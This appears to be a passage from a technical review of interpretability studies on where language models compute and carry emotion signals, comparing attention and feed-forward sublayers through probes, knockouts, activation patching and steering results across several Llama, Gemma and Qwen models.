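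Zeroing the attention output at the colon in every layer would therefore make the model give the same answer to every text. Zeroing every feed-forward output there might also do great damage, but the architecture does not guarantee it. Information about the text must also enter the attention outputs no later than the feed-forward outputs, although a linear probe may still detect it in a feed-forward output first. Both results would hold equally if the model were asked whether the text mentions a dog, so neither is a discovery about emotion.

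The guarantee depends on which tokens the researcher reads. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) probed Llama 3.2 3B for ten emotions using the average of the vectors for all tokens in a text. A probe on the averaged starting vectors, before any layer had run, was right 54.5% of the time. The best probe, at layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. About 83% of the best probe's improvement over guessing was therefore available without any attention, because averaging had already combined the words' vectors.

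### What the argument leaves open

Attention may move an already computed emotion signal to the colon, or it may move only the information the model uses to compute that signal there. The table shows three possibilities for "My dog died last week", with invented sadness scores along a fixed direction.

| Where the model works out "sadness" | Added by attention at the colon | Added by feed-forward at the colon |
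|---|---|---|
| At "dog" and "died", before attention reads them | 3 | 0 |
| In the attention heads, as they move the information | 3 | 0 |
| At the colon, from what attention has delivered | 0 | 3 |

Removing all attention at the colon eliminates the sadness in every row. In the last row, attention's share of the signal is zero, even though the answer depends completely on attention. The first two rows look identical at the colon but describe different mechanisms. If the model works out the emotion at "dog" and "died", feed-forward sublayers may do most of the computation there, and probes or knockouts restricted to the colon would miss it. In the middle row, the attention heads compute the emotion. They can do this because each head multiplies what it reads by learned matrices before adding the result to the stream.

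The attention mask hides later tokens, so the vector at each token can reflect only the text up to that point. In "I thought I had lost my ring, but it was in my pocket", the vector at "lost" cannot reflect the happy ending. Only tokens near the end of such a text could represent its overall emotion.

The architecture also does not determine the layer at which the information arrives. Attention could bring it to the colon in any layer, from the first to the last. When Tak and colleagues asked for the first word of the text instead of the emotion, attention in the final layers mattered most. But in Keeman's results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, a probe at the colon could separate emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly by layer 3 of 32. Reading only the last token therefore does not explain why successful patches are concentrated around layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, so this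 concentration is a real finding about that model.

### The precedent of factual recall

Research on factual recall shows how much the choice of token can matter. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the Space Needle test on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The test adds noise to the subject's name and then restores the original vectors. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

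At the last token of the subject, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, so testing only that token would have missed the feed-forward contribution. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward sublayers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J. It also found that attention in early layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, probably because the model is joining the parts of a name.

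Geva and colleagues examined the same process in more detail in a 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J. To see what a vector contains, they used the model's normal output step to convert it into a ranking of vocabulary words. They then measured what share of the top 50 words also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the feed-forward outputs in early layers at that token cut the share by about 88% on average, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

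They also blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to particular words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. Information from different parts of a prompt can therefore reach the last token at different depths.

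In this account, attention selects information as well as copying it. For 68.2% of the questions, the attention output at the last token in at least one layer ranked the model's eventual answer first, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. In the subject's vector, that answer had an average rank of about 1,000, so the heads had to select it from many other facts. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose learned weights linked the subject to the answer. The heads also depended on earlier processing of the subject, since the extraction rate fell by as much as half when they received subject vectors from early layers instead of later ones.

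*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed, as Geva and colleagues summarise it, that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where localisation methods suggest the model stores it. The paper also points out that restoration tests usually restore several adjacent layers at once, as many as ten in one of its examples. The restoration results therefore support a feed-forward contribution at the subject token, but they are weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact.

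The contributions of attention and feed-forward sublayers also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that GPT and Llama models rely mainly on early feed-forward sublayers, while Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen also rely heavily on early attention. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose instruction-tuned version Tak and colleagues studied most closely, disabling the feed-forward sublayers in the layers where the causal effect was most concentrated reduced that effect by 89%. Disabling attention in the corresponding way reduced it by 11%. The same test gave similar figures for a Qwen model, 84% and 8%, so it did not reveal the role of early attention that separate layer knockouts showed. According to the paper, the knockouts are more reliable.

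Llama 3.2 1B may handle emotion in the same way, with feed-forward sublayers adding information to the vectors at "dog" and "died" before attention collects it. To test this, a researcher could zero the feed-forward outputs in layers 1 to 8 at the text's tokens, but not at the colon, and count how often the model still answers correctly. Zeroing the attention outputs at the same tokens and layers would give a comparison. Asking whether the event happened at work or at home would again be a useful control, because feed-forward sublayers may support the basic meaning of the words as well as the emotion.

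### Tests at other tokens

Knowing of the factual-recall results, Tak and colleagues suspected that the last token of the described event might matter more than the colon, so they repeated their probes, knockouts and patches at each of the last five tokens of the prompt in Llama 3.2 1B. Probe accuracy rose steadily from the earlier tokens to the later ones, and the last token of the event did not stand out. In the interventions, attention at the colon was critical in the middle layers, particularly layer 10, while the other positions showed no such concentration.

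These results suggest that the model does not collect the whole emotion at the last word of the text and then pass it on. But they provide little evidence about the words that convey the emotion. Some of the five tokens belong to "Answer:", so the test covers only the last few words of the text. In "My dog died last week", it might include "last week" but not "dog" or "died".

Changing one token at a time is also a weak test if the evidence is spread across several tokens. If a patch replaces the vector at "week" with one from a joyful text, attention can still draw on the vectors at "dog" and "died". A patch at one token can therefore have no effect even if the text's tokens together contribute a lot.

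Tak and colleagues partly addressed this problem by knocking out a sublayer's output at every token of the prompt at once, one layer at a time. Knocking out attention after layer 10 still had little effect on the answer, so the model has apparently finished moving the information it needs by then, both to the colon and between the words of the text. However, later layers might make up for a single missing one.

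The effect of knocking out early feed-forward outputs at every token would be more useful for the last-token question, but Tak and colleagues discuss only attention when they interpret this test. Such a knockout would also include the colon, so it would still not isolate computation at the words of the text.

### Sentiment collected at punctuation

Attention can also gather information at an intermediate token before it reaches the end of the prompt. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia models and found this for sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They identified a direction in the residual stream along which positive and negative words lie towards opposite ends.

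In one test, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and had it predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They then replaced the attention values, the vectors that heads pass on, with those from a version of the story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the heads could not shift attention to other tokens. Swapping the values at the preference phrases and their commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by nearly as much, 37%.

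The effect also appeared in real film reviews. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews the model had classified correctly. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much.

The result of the test on the last five tokens may depend on how far the text is from the question. Tigges and colleagues found that punctuation becomes more important as that distance grows. The effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrases before them when no irrelevant text came in between, and 1.15 times when there were 22 irrelevant tokens. In Tak and colleagues' prompt, "Answer:" follows the text immediately, so one would expect the final punctuation to matter least. The same model might rely more on intermediate tokens if several sentences separated the event from the question.

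The sentiment study also used patching to test GPT-2 small on simple film reviews with words such as "horrible" and "hated". It found no causal dependence on component outputs at the adjective and the verb, presumably because the words' starting vectors already contained the sentiment. Attention heads could read it from there, without other components processing those words first, and collect it at a later word.

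In "Don't doubt it", the vector at "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side through the layers. Between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, the sign flipped in 78% to 100% of 27 negated examples, depending on how Tigges and colleagues calculated the sentiment direction. The represented sentiment therefore changed at the word itself, well before the end of the prompt. The researchers suspect that feed-forward sublayers contribute substantially, but they focused on attention heads and did not establish this.

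Texts with explicit emotion words may resemble the simple reviews, in which attention can gather emotion that the words already express. Keeman's vignettes contain no such words, so the model has to combine several details, and feed-forward sublayers can contribute more before the information reaches the colon. The attention and feed-forward peaks that Keeman reports come from the texts with explicit words, where this earlier processing is least necessary.

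*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative versions of the same event while varying how the text expresses the sentiment. It starts from a shared sentiment direction and examines whether these variations change the representation in ways that direction doesn't capture. If they do, tracking only that direction from the words to the colon could miss part of what attention carries.

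### Why the two attention maps differ

Attention weights show more directly which tokens the colon draws on, but the two emotion studies describe them very differently. Tak and colleagues recorded the three tokens to which the colon attended most in each head of Llama 3.2 1B, then combined the results for each layer over all the texts. In the early layers, attention focused on syntax. From layer 9, it focused on emotionally important words in the text, until the last few layers, where it fell mainly on the colon itself.

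Keeman instead found that most attention goes to the marker at the start of the prompt, punctuation, the example labels "joy" and "sadness", and the word "emotions" in the question. This ranking was the same for the keyword-rich texts and the vignettes, so Keeman concludes that attention does not explain the difference in performance between them. In this interpretation, the stream gradually accumulates the emotional content, and attention at the colon compares it with the available labels. This is closer to the factual-recall account than to the idea that attention alone supplies the emotion signal.

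A heatmap in the same paper shows, for each head, how the proportion of attention that goes to emotion words differs between the two sets. The differences are close to zero in early layers and largest in layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, 12 to 18 of Llama 3 8B, and 16 to 28 of Gemma 2 9B. All three ranges start about 38% of the way through the network, and the first includes Tak and colleagues' layer 9. Some difference is unavoidable, because attention cannot fall on emotion words that the vignettes do not contain, but that would not explain why it appears mainly in these layers.

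The written summary and the heatmap are compatible if emotion words receive a small share of attention that varies with depth. A ranking over the whole network can hide this share, partly because the words of the prompt recur every time and the words of the texts do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "joy" in the example receives 5% of the attention in all 80 prompts, while "devastated" receives 8% in the only prompt that contains it. Averaged over the 80 prompts, "joy" scores 5% and "devastated" scores 0.1%.

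The weights also leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. Heads often put much of their weight on the start marker when they have little to add, and its value vector can be short. In the following invented example, "died" receives a tenth of the weight but supplies half of the total:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
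| Example labels | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| "died" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Tigges and colleagues prefer to multiply attention weights by the length of the value vectors, because this filters for significant information. The measure still ignores the direction of the vectors, so a long vector may have nothing to do with emotion.

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *Emotion is not External Knowledge* that both patterns can occur in the same heads. They studied Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, using pairs such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same text with "rotten" in place of "delicious". They patched one head at a time at the last token to find heads that affected the predicted emotion. Of these, they kept the 4 to 20 heads per model that gave the most attention and value weight to content words in ordinary dialogues.

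Among the content words that the selected heads attended to most, emotion words were 1.37 to 1.58 times as common as in the dialogue turn as a whole. Randomly chosen heads from the early, middle and late layers had lower ratios in every model, though all were above 1. Yet the share of the selected heads' attention that went to uninformative tokens, such as the start marker, was about 25% in Gemma, 40% in Qwen and 60% in Llama. The selected heads came from early, middle and late layers, so the transfer of emotional information to the last token need not happen only in the middle layers.

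Attention weights don't measure how much the answer depends on a token. In Tak and colleagues' map, attention stays on emotional words for several layers after layer 10, but knocking out attention in those layers hardly changes the answer. The later heads may be reading information that the residual stream at the colon already contains.

### Attention to emotional words while a model replies

Bollepally and colleagues measured attention while the model wrote a reply, when the reading position moves forward with each new token. They gave 200 opening messages from a dataset of emotional conversations to Llama 3.2 3B and asked it to respond as a medical assistant and rate how emotional the situation was. Emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other tokens in the user's message, with the highest values in layers 10 to 15 of 28.

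Emotion-related tokens still received little of the total attention. Averaged over all layers, heads and generation steps, the user's whole message received 5.8% of the attention. The start marker received 34.8%, the instructions and chat formatting 44.7%, and the reply so far 14.7%. If a message had 20 tokens and five were emotion-related, a ratio of 1.89 would give those five about 2% of all attention. At layer 13, where their share was highest, emotion-related tokens received 7.5%. The same data could therefore resemble Keeman's description if a study reported only the totals, or Tak and colleagues' map if it compared words within the message.

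The definition of an emotion-related token affects what the ratio means. Bollepally and colleagues counted a token if its vector at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the direction for the message's emotion, rather than using a list of emotion words. A comma whose vector reflected the emotion of the preceding phrase could therefore qualify, while an emotion word with an unusual vector might not. Because the selection uses layer 11, the higher attention in nearby layers is not fully independent evidence that emotion processing happens there. Repeating the selection with vectors from layers 5 and 20 would show whether the peak stays between layers 10 and 15.

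## Which sublayer do interventions point to?

Interventions published since Tak and colleagues' study do not consistently point to attention. In Keeman's knockouts, feed-forward sublayers were critical at least as often as attention sublayers. Maheswaran and Desarkar had little success transferring an emotion by patching either sublayer's outputs. Two other studies, one of models writing with a given emotion and one of models describing images, found that attention heads and feed-forward neurons both matter, but their methods could not show which sublayer matters more.

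### Keeman's knockouts

Keeman zeroed the output of one sublayer at a time and called a layer critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%. The table gives the number of critical layers in each model.

| Model (number of layers) | Keyword-rich: attention | Keyword-rich: feed-forward | Vignettes: attention | Vignettes: feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct (16) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
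| Llama 1B base (16) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 8B instruct (32) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B base (32) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 9B instruct (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 9B base (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Feed-forward has the higher count in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the other three are ties at zero. On the keyword-rich texts, which gave rise to the suggestion about attention, the six models together have 3 critical attention layers and 12 critical feed-forward layers. (Keeman's text once gives 13 critical attention layers for the vignettes in the first model, where the table has 12.)

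The most damaging knockout that Keeman describes was nevertheless of attention. Zeroing the attention output at layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B reduced accuracy by 52.5% on the keyword-rich texts and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Tak and colleagues found that attention mattered most at layer 10 of the same model, which may be the same layer if Keeman counted from 0. So both studies found an important attention sublayer near this depth.

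The counts do not measure how far each layer exceeds the threshold. Four feed-forward layers whose knockouts each cause a 21% drop would outnumber one attention layer whose knockout causes a 52.5% drop. The main text does not specify whether the knockouts cover every token or only the colon. If they cover every token, the feed-forward counts include computation at the words of the text, which Tak and colleagues' main knockouts left intact.

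In Keeman's results, critical attention layers almost disappear as models grow. Summed over both sets of texts, they fall from 22 in the two 1B models to one in the four larger models, while critical feed-forward layers fall from 31 to 13. Keeman describes a shift from attention to feed-forward processing, but critical feed-forward layers already outnumber critical attention layers in both 1B models.

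Larger models still need attention, because it is the only way information about the text reaches the colon. But a single layer is a smaller part of a 42-layer model than of a 16-layer one, and other layers may be able to replace it.

### Percentages of what?

The accuracy drops are probably percentages of the answers that the model originally got right. A drop of 91.7 percentage points would require an original accuracy of at least 91.7%. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B is unlikely to have reached that on texts without emotion words, even with fewer labels to choose from, since it matched the writer's label for only 42% of the texts in Tak and colleagues' study.

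If the percentage does refer to originally correct answers, it could mean 11 lost out of 12, 22 out of 24, or any similar fraction up to 88 out of 96. If there were originally 24 correct answers, losing five would make a layer critical. The rise from 1 to 12 critical attention layers between the two sets of texts could then partly reflect a small sample. The comparison between attention and feed-forward sublayers is safer, because both counts use the same texts.

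After the layer 9 knockout, accuracy on the vignettes was at most 8.3%, regardless of how Keeman calculated the drop. This is below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight emotions. The model may have lost the information it needed to identify the emotion, or the ability to do the task at all.

Patching could help distinguish these explanations, but Keeman tabulates patching results only for the residual stream. At the best layers, patches between keyword-rich texts succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases, and patches between vignettes in 44.6% to 62.5%. These figures are not evidence for one sublayer over the other, because the residual stream combines the outputs of both.

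### Why patching worked in one study and not in another

Maheswaran and Desarkar patched attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, using the same two-example prompt as Tak and colleagues. They published results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which Tak and colleagues had also tested. Patching the residual stream worked well, but patching attention or feed-forward outputs had low success, even across five consecutive layers.

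From this they conclude that emotion information is distributed across layers, and that to change the model's answer "we essentially have to rewrite the residual stream in the later layers". The low success of the other two patches is more informative. It doesn't favor attention over feed-forward layers, because patching feed-forward outputs had low success too.

Tak and colleagues kept only texts that the model labelled correctly, but Maheswaran and Desarkar mention no such filter. Without it, if a model labels 60% of texts correctly, even a patch that perfectly transfers the model's answer for the source text would produce the source writer's label only 60% of the time. But this would also lower the success rate of residual-stream patches, which was high, so the missing filter cannot fully explain the result.

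The number of emotions is an even less likely explanation. Maheswaran and Desarkar used six emotions instead of 13, which should make a transfer easier. If a patch only disrupted the answer and the model output another label at random, that label would be the source emotion one time in five with six labels, but one time in twelve with 13. There are also fewer near misses with six labels, such as "pride" instead of "joy".

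The choice of texts also cannot fully explain the difference, because Maheswaran and Desarkar patched texts from crowd-enVENT as well as Twitter posts, dialogues and scenarios written by a language model.

Model size is a more plausible reason, since larger models need a wider window of layers. Tak and colleagues give their most detailed results for Llama 3.2 1B, where five layers make up about twice as large a share of the network as in Llama 3.1 8B.

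The two studies may also be describing similar results differently. Both show their patching results as heatmaps, where a band of layers can stand out even if most patches fail. If attention patches succeeded 25% of the time in the middle layers and 2% elsewhere, one team could reasonably call the effect localised while the other called the success rate low. Repeating the experiment on the same pairs of texts, with and without the filter and with windows of five, nine and thirteen layers, would settle much of the disagreement.

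### Heads and neurons in emotion expression

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) intervened on both sublayers while a model expressed an emotion. They gave Llama 3.2 3B short descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. The 480 descriptions contain no emotion words, and each appears with all six instructions.

In this task, attention can copy the emotion from a word such as "anger" in the instruction, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Once the researchers had subtracted what the six versions of each event share, a linear probe could separate the emotions perfectly after the first layer. Emotion information may therefore take a different route in this experiment than it does when a model has to recognize the emotion.

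Wang and colleagues ranked the components of each sublayer separately, using the emotion directions for that sublayer. They scored each neuron by how much it adds along the direction. They scored each attention head by zeroing it and measuring how far the stream's score fell immediately after that head's sublayer.

They describe the head ranking as causal and the neuron ranking as analytical, but the two measure the same kind of thing. An attention output is the sum of its heads' contributions. If v is the emotion direction and a_i is what head i adds, then

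```
score with head i zeroed = v·(h_prev + a − a_i) = original score − v·a_i
```

The score falls by exactly the amount the head had added along v. Both rankings therefore measure only direct contributions within a layer, not effects on later layers.

The next tests do include such effects. Wang and colleagues removed the top-ranked components from every layer and added up the stream's emotion scores over all layers. In Llama, the total fell steeply when they removed the first few components and then levelled off, while removing random components had little effect. They repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, with these changes in the total score:

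| Removed from every layer | Top-ranked, range over six emotions | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | −71 to −200 | −0.3 |
| 128 neurons | −549 to −674 | −10 |
| 1 head | −62 to −153 | −129 |
| 4 heads | −241 to −355 | −210 |
| 8 heads | −434 to −562 | −323 |

The neuron results are clearly specific to the selected neurons, but the head results are much less specific. For five of the six emotions, removing one random head per layer lowered the emotion score more than removing the top-ranked head did. A lower score after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head has a special role in emotion.

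One likely reason is that a head is a much larger part of the model than a neuron. In a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, one head is 3% of the heads, while two neurons are 0.02% of the neurons. For the same reason, the table can't show which sublayer matters more.

Removing almost any head does damage, but boosting heads gave a more specific result. Adding an emotion signal to the top-ranked head in each layer of Qwen raised the score by 17 to 112, compared with 1.2 for a random head, so some heads can promote an emotion far more effectively than others.

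### How Wang and colleagues measured each sublayer's influence

To compare sublayers, Wang and colleagues added a small push along the local emotion direction to the residual stream, right after one sublayer. They then measured how far the final stream moved along the reference direction for that emotion:

```
influence = shift in the final stream / size of the push
```

This score reflects how the rest of the network affects a change made at that point, not how much emotion signal the sublayer adds. If no later sublayer reacted to the push, and the local and reference directions were identical, the push would reach the end unchanged. Every sublayer would then have an influence of 1, including one that normally adds nothing to the emotion signal.

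The October 2025 version of the paper gives no scores for individual sublayers. Even if it did, a higher score after attention than after the feed-forward sublayer would mainly show that changes made there have more effect later.

The researchers used the scores to assemble a circuit for each emotion, with an average of ten heads or neurons per sublayer. They included a minimum number from every sublayer and more from the influential ones. Boosting these components, without any instruction about emotion, produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies on new events. Adding emotion directions to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20 produced it in 91.22%.

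These figures show that the selected components are enough to produce an emotional reply, but Wang and colleagues designed the circuit to include both heads and neurons. They do not report how often replies had the intended emotion when they boosted only heads or only neurons.

They find that the overlap between the circuits of different emotions is 0.45 for heads and 0.06 for neurons, which they interpret as shared attention pathways and emotion-specific feed-forward parts. Some of this contrast arises because there are far fewer heads than neurons to choose from. Llama 3.2 3B has 24 heads and 8,192 neurons per layer, so two random selections of ten from the same layer would share about four heads but almost never a neuron.

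### Emotion in images

In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe the emotion in a picture. They paired emotional images with neutral versions made by an image-editing model, and combined each pair with a text about a neutral event. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, has 36 layers, numbered from 0.

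They patched vectors at the image tokens, the text tokens, and the last token. In layers 0 to 7, patching the image tokens improved the emotion score most, by 15.0%. In layers 8 to 18, patching the text tokens improved it most, by 16.2%, and from layer 19, patching the last token did, by 17.3%. This suggests that the emotion signal passes from the image tokens to the text tokens in the middle layers and reaches the last token later. Reading only the last token would miss much of this process.

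The patches do not separate attention from feed-forward outputs, so Zhang and colleagues next looked for individual heads and neurons. They selected heads that, when patched, moved a later attention output towards the emotion direction. Then they traced back to the feed-forward neurons that influenced these heads.

This order of work favours attention, because the results would not include a neuron that adds emotion directly to the last token's stream without affecting one of the selected heads. The researchers also traced neurons only through the heads' keys, which determine where a head attends, so they could have missed neurons that change the values, and thus the information a head passes on.

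One test made the selected heads attend more strongly to the image, and another amplified the selected neurons. Each changed about 3.5% of the heads or neurons. The table gives the scores on three emotion benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Intervention | MER2023 | CMU-MOSI | OV-MERD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| Selected heads | 59.1 | 55.9 | 47.4 |
| Random heads | 56.4 | 53.8 | 41.9 |
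| Selected neurons | 59.1 | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| Random neurons | 55.0 | 49.8 | 41.1 |

The selected heads did as well as the selected neurons on one benchmark and slightly better on the other two. But random heads achieved about half of the selected heads' improvement on two of the benchmarks, while random neurons achieved no more than a fifth of the selected neurons' improvement on any benchmark. Making almost any head attend more to the image may help a model describe it, whatever the head normally does. The two interventions also differ in strength, since Zhang and colleagues doubled the attention scores but multiplied the neurons' activations by 1.5.

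### What zeroing removes besides emotion

Part of an attention or feed-forward output is the same for nearly every text, and later layers may depend on that part to work normally. Zeroing the output removes this part along with the information about the emotion, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to emotion.

Suppose that later layers rely on the residual stream's score along some direction. In this example, with invented numbers, the attention sublayer adds 3 to the score for joyful texts and 1 for sad ones. The feed-forward sublayer adds 8.2 for joyful texts and 7.8 for sad ones.

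| Sublayer | Average addition | Difference between joy and sadness | Change when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2 | 2 | −3 or −1 |
| Feed-forward | 8 | 0.4 | −8.2 or −7.8 |

Zeroing the feed-forward output would probably do more damage than zeroing the attention output, although attention contributes five times as much to the difference between the emotions. If real feed-forward outputs have a larger constant part, this could explain some of the higher feed-forward counts in Keeman's results.

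Keeman repeated the knockouts with noise instead of zeros and found the same pattern, with higher counts throughout. This rules out an artefact that only zeros would cause. But noise also removes the constant part of the output, so the agreement does not rule out an artefact caused by that removal.

A better method is to replace the output with its average over many texts. In the example, this would change the score by 1 for attention and 0.2 for feed-forward, in proportion to what each contributes to the difference between the emotions. Researchers can also substitute the output from another text, as Tak and colleagues did in their patches, so their patching evidence for the middle layers is less exposed to this problem than their knockout evidence.

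### Compensation for a missing component

Later parts of a model can also make up for what a knockout removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs from other prompts in factual recall, and found that another layer often compensated. It also found that late feed-forward sublayers tend to lower the score of the most likely next token. If a knockout reduces the score of "sadness" and these sublayers then subtract less from it, they offset part of the drop.

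*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single attention heads in Pythia 1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data. It compares the actual change in the right token's score with the change one would expect from the loss of the head's direct contribution:

```
self-repair = actual change − expected change
```

If a head directly adds 3.0 to the score, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 1.2, the self-repair is −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, although it was usually incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or feed-forward sublayers after them, so some of the repair must come from another source, such as the final normalisation.

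Compensation can also distort a comparison between sublayers if one kind is easier to replace. Suppose the attention sublayers in layers 10 and 12 can each bring information from "died" to the colon, but only one feed-forward sublayer can turn that information into "sadness". Removing either attention output alone would have little effect on the answer, while removing the feed-forward output would change it. A count of critical layers would then be 0 for attention and 1 for feed-forward, even though the answer depends on both.

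This may partly explain why critical attention layers are so rare in Keeman's larger models, a pattern Keeman also attributes to redundant pathways. Removing attention outputs from two or more layers together would show whether those layers compensate for one another. If removing layers 10 and 12 together caused a far larger loss than the two separate losses combined, each had been compensating for the other.

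### Measuring partial changes instead of widening the window

Patching several layers at once reduces the problem of compensation but makes it harder to tell which layer was responsible. The emotion studies need wide windows partly because they count only complete changes of answer, so a patch that moves the model most of the way from "sadness" to "joy" counts as no change.

Zhang and colleagues describe a standard measure that also captures partial changes. Let d be the score of "joy" minus the score of "sadness" at the end of the network. For a patch from a joyful source text into a sad target text,

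```
effect = (d_patched − d_target) / (d_source − d_target)
```

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully transferred the difference. Suppose again that attention in each of three layers adds 1.0 to the score of the text's emotion, so that d is −3 for the sad text and +3 for the joyful one. Patching one layer changes d to −1, and the effect is

```
(−1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 1/3
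```

The model still outputs "sadness", but the measure correctly assigns a third of the effect to this layer. Zhang and colleagues could not use the measure because their model generates free descriptions instead of choosing one word. The measure would suit the one-word answers in Tak and colleagues' prompt. Researchers could apply it to attention and feed-forward outputs one layer at a time, without needing a success rate high enough to stand out on a heatmap.

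### Location and control

The component that normally supplies a signal may not be the best place to change it, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* showed for facts. The localisation can still be correct, because patching can identify which components carry information in an ordinary run, while an edit only has to add something that later layers will use.

Successfully controlling emotion is therefore also weak evidence about which sublayer it comes from. Wang and colleagues controlled Llama's replies with directions they extracted after the feed-forward sublayers. But they added these directions to the residual stream, where later layers can use them regardless of which sublayer normally supplies the emotion.

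Their results for Qwen show that location and control can be only loosely related. The table shows how much the emotion score rose when they boosted the top-ranked components in each layer, and how often two control methods produced the intended emotion. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream, and the circuit method boosts selected heads and neurons, here at twice the usual strength.

| Emotion | Rise from two neurons | Rise from one head | Steering accuracy | Circuit accuracy |
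|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 82 | 17 | 3.7% | 100% |
| Surprise | 64 | 112 | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Happiness | 57 | 34 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Sadness | 48 | 28 | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Fear | 28.1 | 22 | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Anger | 27.7 | 42 | 0.6% | 18.3% |

Steering almost always failed for the four negative emotions, although Wang and colleagues had found neurons and heads that promote each of them. They suspect that safety training makes Qwen harder to steer toward these emotions. The circuit method worked much better for disgust than for anger, so either safety training does not affect all negative emotions equally, or the circuit method partly overcomes it.

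Ranking the emotions by neuron effect gives the same order as ranking them by the circuit's accuracy, but ranking them by head effect does not. Disgust has the smallest head effect but the highest accuracy, and anger has the second-largest head effect but the lowest accuracy. This is weak evidence that feed-forward neurons matter more for control in this model. But there are only six emotions, the neuron and accuracy rankings match less closely when the researchers boost more neurons, and the circuits are built from the same top-ranked components. A direct test would be to boost only the circuit's heads, then only its neurons, and count the successful replies each time.

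## Is there a uniform mid-layer phenomenon to explain?

Keeman contrasts an attention-dominant signal with "a uniform mid-layer phenomenon". Studies do not find emotion at a consistent depth, so this contrast does not matter. In the residual stream, reported depths range from the first layer to the last. Differences between models explain only part of this range, because the depth also varies widely within a single model.

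### One model, four depths

Four teams have trained emotion probes on the residual stream of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, gave the model Twitter posts with no instruction and read the last token of each post. Their probes did best at layer 4. Bollepally and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in short descriptions of personal experiences, and their best layer was 11. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, put Reddit comments into the model's chat format and got their best result at layer 14. Maheswaran and Desarkar used the same Twitter posts as Di Palma and colleagues but put a question about the emotion before each one, and their best layer was 22. The teams do not all number layers the same way, but this shifts the results by at most one layer.

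All four teams used the same model, so nothing about its architecture or training can explain the differences by itself.

Even "the last token" refers to different things in different prompts. In a prompt with no instruction, it is the end of the post, so its starting vector already reflects one word of the text. In Zhang and Zhong's chat format, it is part of the formatting that follows every comment, so its starting vector is the same for all of them. Their probe on these vectors was right 14% of the time, the rate for guessing among seven labels.

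Pooling across all tokens moves the best layer even earlier. When Di Palma and colleagues concatenated the average, maximum and minimum of the token vectors, the best layer in Llama 3.2 3B moved from 4 to 1, and accuracy rose from 69% to 82%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it moved from 4 to 0, and accuracy rose from 69% to 87%. Many of the posts probably contain words that reveal the emotion, and pooling gives the probe direct access to them.

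### Other models and other measures

Three other teams measured something other than probe accuracy. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) counted the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that respond selectively to an emotion. A neuron qualified if its highest activation in a text separated one emotion from all the others with an AUROC above 0.9.

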